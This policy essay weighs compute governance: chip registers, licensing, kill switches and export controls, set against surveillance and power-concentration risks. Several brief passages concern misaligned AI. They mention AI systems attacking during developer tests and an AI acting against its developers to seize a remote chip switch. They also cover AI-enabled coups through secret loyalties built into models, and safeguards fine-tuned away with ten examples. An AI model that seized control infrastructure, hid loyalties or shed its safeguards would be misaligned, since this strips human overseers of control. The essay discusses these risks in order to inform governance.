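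The history of nuclear controls doesn't fit well with Ansari's claim that they developed in that order. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, two years before the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their missiles. It is still sensible to start with the tools that work. The danger is that governments and companies will get used to the powers they acquire first and refuse to share them later.

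### The case against central control

An authority that rations compute has to know who is using it, and may want to know why. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, argues that this could lead to worldwide surveillance and repression. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested that humanity might need much stronger global policing to survive some future inventions. Thierer points out that scientists use the same tools for good and bad purposes, so inspectors would have to watch all their work. That could discourage research that makes AI safer. He also asks who would set up, fund and run such a system, and doubts that every government would give it access.

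This objection is strong against the draft treaty, under which officials could question researchers about their work, but much weaker against a register of large data centres. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were data-centre AI chips. But that small share understates how intrusive inspections could be. Millions of people now tell chatbots about their health, jobs and politics, and those conversations pass through these chips, so an inspector who could read what the chips were processing would learn far more than one who only counted them.

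A government could also use control over compute against its opponents without openly banning anything. An official who disliked a university's research could delay its licence and call the delay a security review. The university would struggle to prove the real motive, especially under a system like American export licensing, where courts rarely examine individual decisions.

Large companies might use the same controls against smaller rivals, which is one form of regulatory capture. If approval for a training run cost $5 million, a company spending $1 billion on the run would barely notice, but a start-up with $10 million would lose half its budget. The large company would have a commercial reason to lobby for strict rules, whether or not those rules made anyone safer.

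In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, warned that strict licensing would leave the most powerful models with governments and a few companies, concentrating power in a way that society could not sustain. He preferred regulating how people use AI over regulating its development. Rules on use would leave more people free to build models, but they could miss harm that a model does before release, such as the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems during tests.

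A remote switch would be dangerous even if an honest government controlled it. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, might seize it and disable computers that people depend on. An intruder who breaks into one cloud company today can affect only that company's customers, whereas a stolen key that worked on every chip could disable all the chips. The thief could also use the key to keep forbidden chips running. A central register of chips would create a similar but smaller risk, because it would show thieves and foreign spies where the chips are.

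### How a small group could use AI to take power

People who want to seize a country have always needed help. Soldiers have to obey them and officials have to keep the government running, so a coup can fail if enough people refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing those people's work. They describe three dangers:

- A political or company leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader.
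- Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that an army or government later adopts.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The number of chips a group has limits how many copies of an AI system it can run. A group that could also switch off other people's chips would leave its opponents without comparable help from AI. It would be especially dangerous to let one person control both the largest cluster and the power to switch off everyone else's. Belfield's plan for an allied partnership would bring similar powers close together.

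Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to make sure no one person can direct enough of it to carry out a coup. They also want experts to test AI systems for secret loyalties. They would avoid a single central project unless a country needed one to reduce other risks.

Dividing chips among several owners protects well against one group having sole access to the best AI. It does less to prevent secret loyalties, since an engineer at any of the owners could build one into a model. Guarding against that would require outsiders to be able to inspect each company's models. The case for having several companies therefore doesn't justify exempting them from oversight.

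No group has yet taken over a country in this way, and the argument depends on AI that can replace officers and officials, not just help them. But governments would need to put the safeguards in place early, because a group that had succeeded could abolish them.

### Whether control is already concentrated

Supporters of compute governance reply that a few companies already own most of the AI chips, and that one manufacturer makes nearly all the advanced ones. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues wrote that control over computing in general was fairly widely distributed, but that the supply of AI chips and large data centres was extremely concentrated. They saw no sign that providers were using this position for political purposes, though they thought it could happen. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) cites research showing that control over data and computing can strengthen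 both states and private companies. Supporters therefore see government inaction as a choice to leave existing power unchecked.

This argument is convincing for powers that somebody already has, but less so for new ones. Amazon can close a customer's account, so giving the customer a quick appeal would reduce Amazon's power without giving anyone else much more. Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch. If that is true, a law requiring one would create a new power over other people's chips.

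Sharing power among several rivals also gives developers alternatives when one refuses to serve them, which a single licensing body would not. A developer refused by Amazon, for example, can try Google or Microsoft.

### Guardrails that each arrangement could adopt

Sastry and colleagues would exclude consumer chips and small clusters from compute controls. They say that renting enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost at least $100 million. Their own assumptions give a much higher figure. They take an H100 with a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second, running at 30% of that speed and costing $5.60 an hour:

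10²⁶ ÷ (990 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 3,600) ≈ 94 million chip-hours

94 million × $5.60 ≈ $520 million

Rental prices have since fallen, but few universities or start-ups could pay even a fraction of that. Every arrangement could exempt small users, and the EU threshold and the Chip Security Act already don't affect most of them. The exemption is harder to keep when consumer chips become very fast. In 2023 the American export controls restricted a gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090. The exemption would be hardest to keep under the draft treaty, because its limit of 16 H100s is so low that developers might try to get around it with gaming chips.

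Checks can also protect privacy by revealing only whether someone has obeyed a rule. Nuclear inspectors have developed devices called information barriers, which examine a warhead and show whether it passes an agreed test but hide the measurements. Cloud companies could do something similar now by reporting a customer's total compute without revealing the customer's data or code. Jointly signed chips could eventually prove the total without relying on the cloud company's word. This guardrail is less useful for export licensing, because officials need to know who the buyer is.

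Legislatures can pass laws limiting which controls officials may use, what information they may demand and whom the rules cover. Sastry and colleagues also suggest court review, protection for whistleblowers, and an inspector general, an official who investigates the regulator from inside. The EU already offers court review. Congress could expand it by ending the exemption of export licensing from the Administrative Procedure Act, and a treaty could set similar limits on an inspectorate. Nvidia and the companies that signed the White House accord can make binding promises in contracts, but they can usually renegotiate them, and Pax Silica's declarations are not binding.

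The same paper recommends restricting compute in advance only when the possible harm is so large that nobody could pay for it afterwards. That standard would cover help with a biological weapon but not most fraud, for which courts can order compensation.

Technical limits also need regular review, because they can become too strict as well as too loose. Sastry and colleagues recommend a review at least every year. American law already requires a review at least every two years of the list of dangerous germs and toxins that laboratories must register. The European Commission could easily review its threshold on such a schedule, since it already has the power to change the threshold. The AI Overwatch Act would instead freeze the export thresholds for at least two years. This would stop a President from loosening them to sell more chips, but it would also keep limits that had become pointless.

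An expiry date on a government's power to restrict chips can protect chip owners, who regain their freedom unless the legislature renews the power. But putting the expiry date on a chip's operating licence can protect the government's control, because the owner loses the use of the chip unless the government renews the licence. Congress and the EU could set an end date for government powers, and a treaty could do the same for inspectors' powers. But legislatures often renew such powers, as Congress has repeatedly done with the 2008 law that allows surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants.

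Any of the arrangements could require a second party's consent for the most drastic decisions, so that no one holds all the authority. BIS could need a judge's approval to cut off a foreign data centre, and a cloud company could need a regulator's approval to disconnect a large developer. The consortium and the jointly signed chips already include shared control. Shared control is less suitable for routine permissions, because vetoes could block useful work, including research that would make AI safer.

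### What weakens every controller

Guardrails restrain a controller, but better algorithms reduce what it can control in the first place. On the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, developers become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer with one twenty-fifth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in about three years:

3ᵗ = 25

t = ln 25 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.9 years

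By then the leader would probably have a better model, because it could use the same improvements on more chips. Sastry and colleagues therefore expect the most advanced models to keep needing more compute, even as older abilities come to need less. Control over chips can delay the spread of a dangerous ability and give people time to prepare, but it can't stop the spread permanently.

The delay may be much shorter than the formula suggests, as it was with DeepSeek's R1. A developer can also train a smaller model on a large model's answers, which is called distillation. Ansari describes how a company could train a large model above a compute threshold, never release it, and sell a smaller model distilled from it.

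Small changes to a finished model are even harder to control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers weakened a commercial model's safeguards with ten training examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. No limit on compute could catch a change that small. Finished models are also getting cheaper to run. The price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. But one computer can run only a few copies of a model, so running one on a very large scale still requires a data centre.

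Training is also becoming less dependent on a single site. Chips normally exchange results constantly during training, so developers keep them close together. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model and the sites combine their changes only occasionally. Contributors on several continents trained INTELLECT-1 this way, and Ansari notes that they combined their results about every 38 minutes. The model has 10 billion parameters and its developers trained it on a trillion tokens:

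6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10²² FLOP

That is less than 1% of the EU threshold, so the method has worked at a modest scale. Researchers don't know whether it can keep up with the most advanced models. If it can, it would weaken an international inspectorate most, because inspectors rely on finding large sites. It would weaken export licensing less, because developers would still need about as many chips in total.

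Some states are trying to escape control by making their own chips. Ansari cites one author who considers China generations behind in important manufacturing equipment, and another who says Chinese chips are approaching recent Western designs. Both could be right, because a manufacturer can make a good chip slowly and expensively on old machines. The number of chips China can make therefore matters at least as much as the quality of its best ones.

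Huawei's shipments of AI processors in China almost doubled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. But Epoch AI estimates that the world's new computing capacity grows about two and a half times in a year. At that rate, Huawei's share of new capacity fell unless its chips also became much faster.

Even a small share can be enough to break a fixed limit. Suppose each of the 572,000 processors that Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026 can do a third as much as an H100, and their owners link them all for one training run at 40% of peak speed:

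572,000 × ⅓ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 7.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

They would reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a day and a half, and 10²⁷ FLOP in about five months. Nobody is likely to link them all, because their owners need them for other work. But withholding Nvidia's chips no longer guarantees that China stays below even the higher limit.

Strict controls may also encourage this competition. Ansari describes a mathematical model of export controls in which very strict rules speed up the rival's own chip development, while very loose ones let smuggling continue. Gomes adds that restrictions can push activity to places where regulators can't see it. He cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 each, that would be roughly 5,000 chips, less than 1% of the number Epoch AI estimates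 were smuggled into China through 2025.

Gomes also cites DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that export controls can't prevent capable models. But DeepSeek said it trained the underlying V3 model on Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first controls and could legally sell to China until October 2023. R1 shows what a developer could do under rules with a large gap, but it is much weaker evidence of what one could do without advanced American chips.

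One response is to give people a reason to stay within the system. Gomes suggests that subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more users where regulators can see them. A consortium could offer this access to countries that followed its rules, and the United States could offer it to companies in countries such as Malaysia. It would not attract people determined to hide, or a government like China's, which has told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips they could still get legally.
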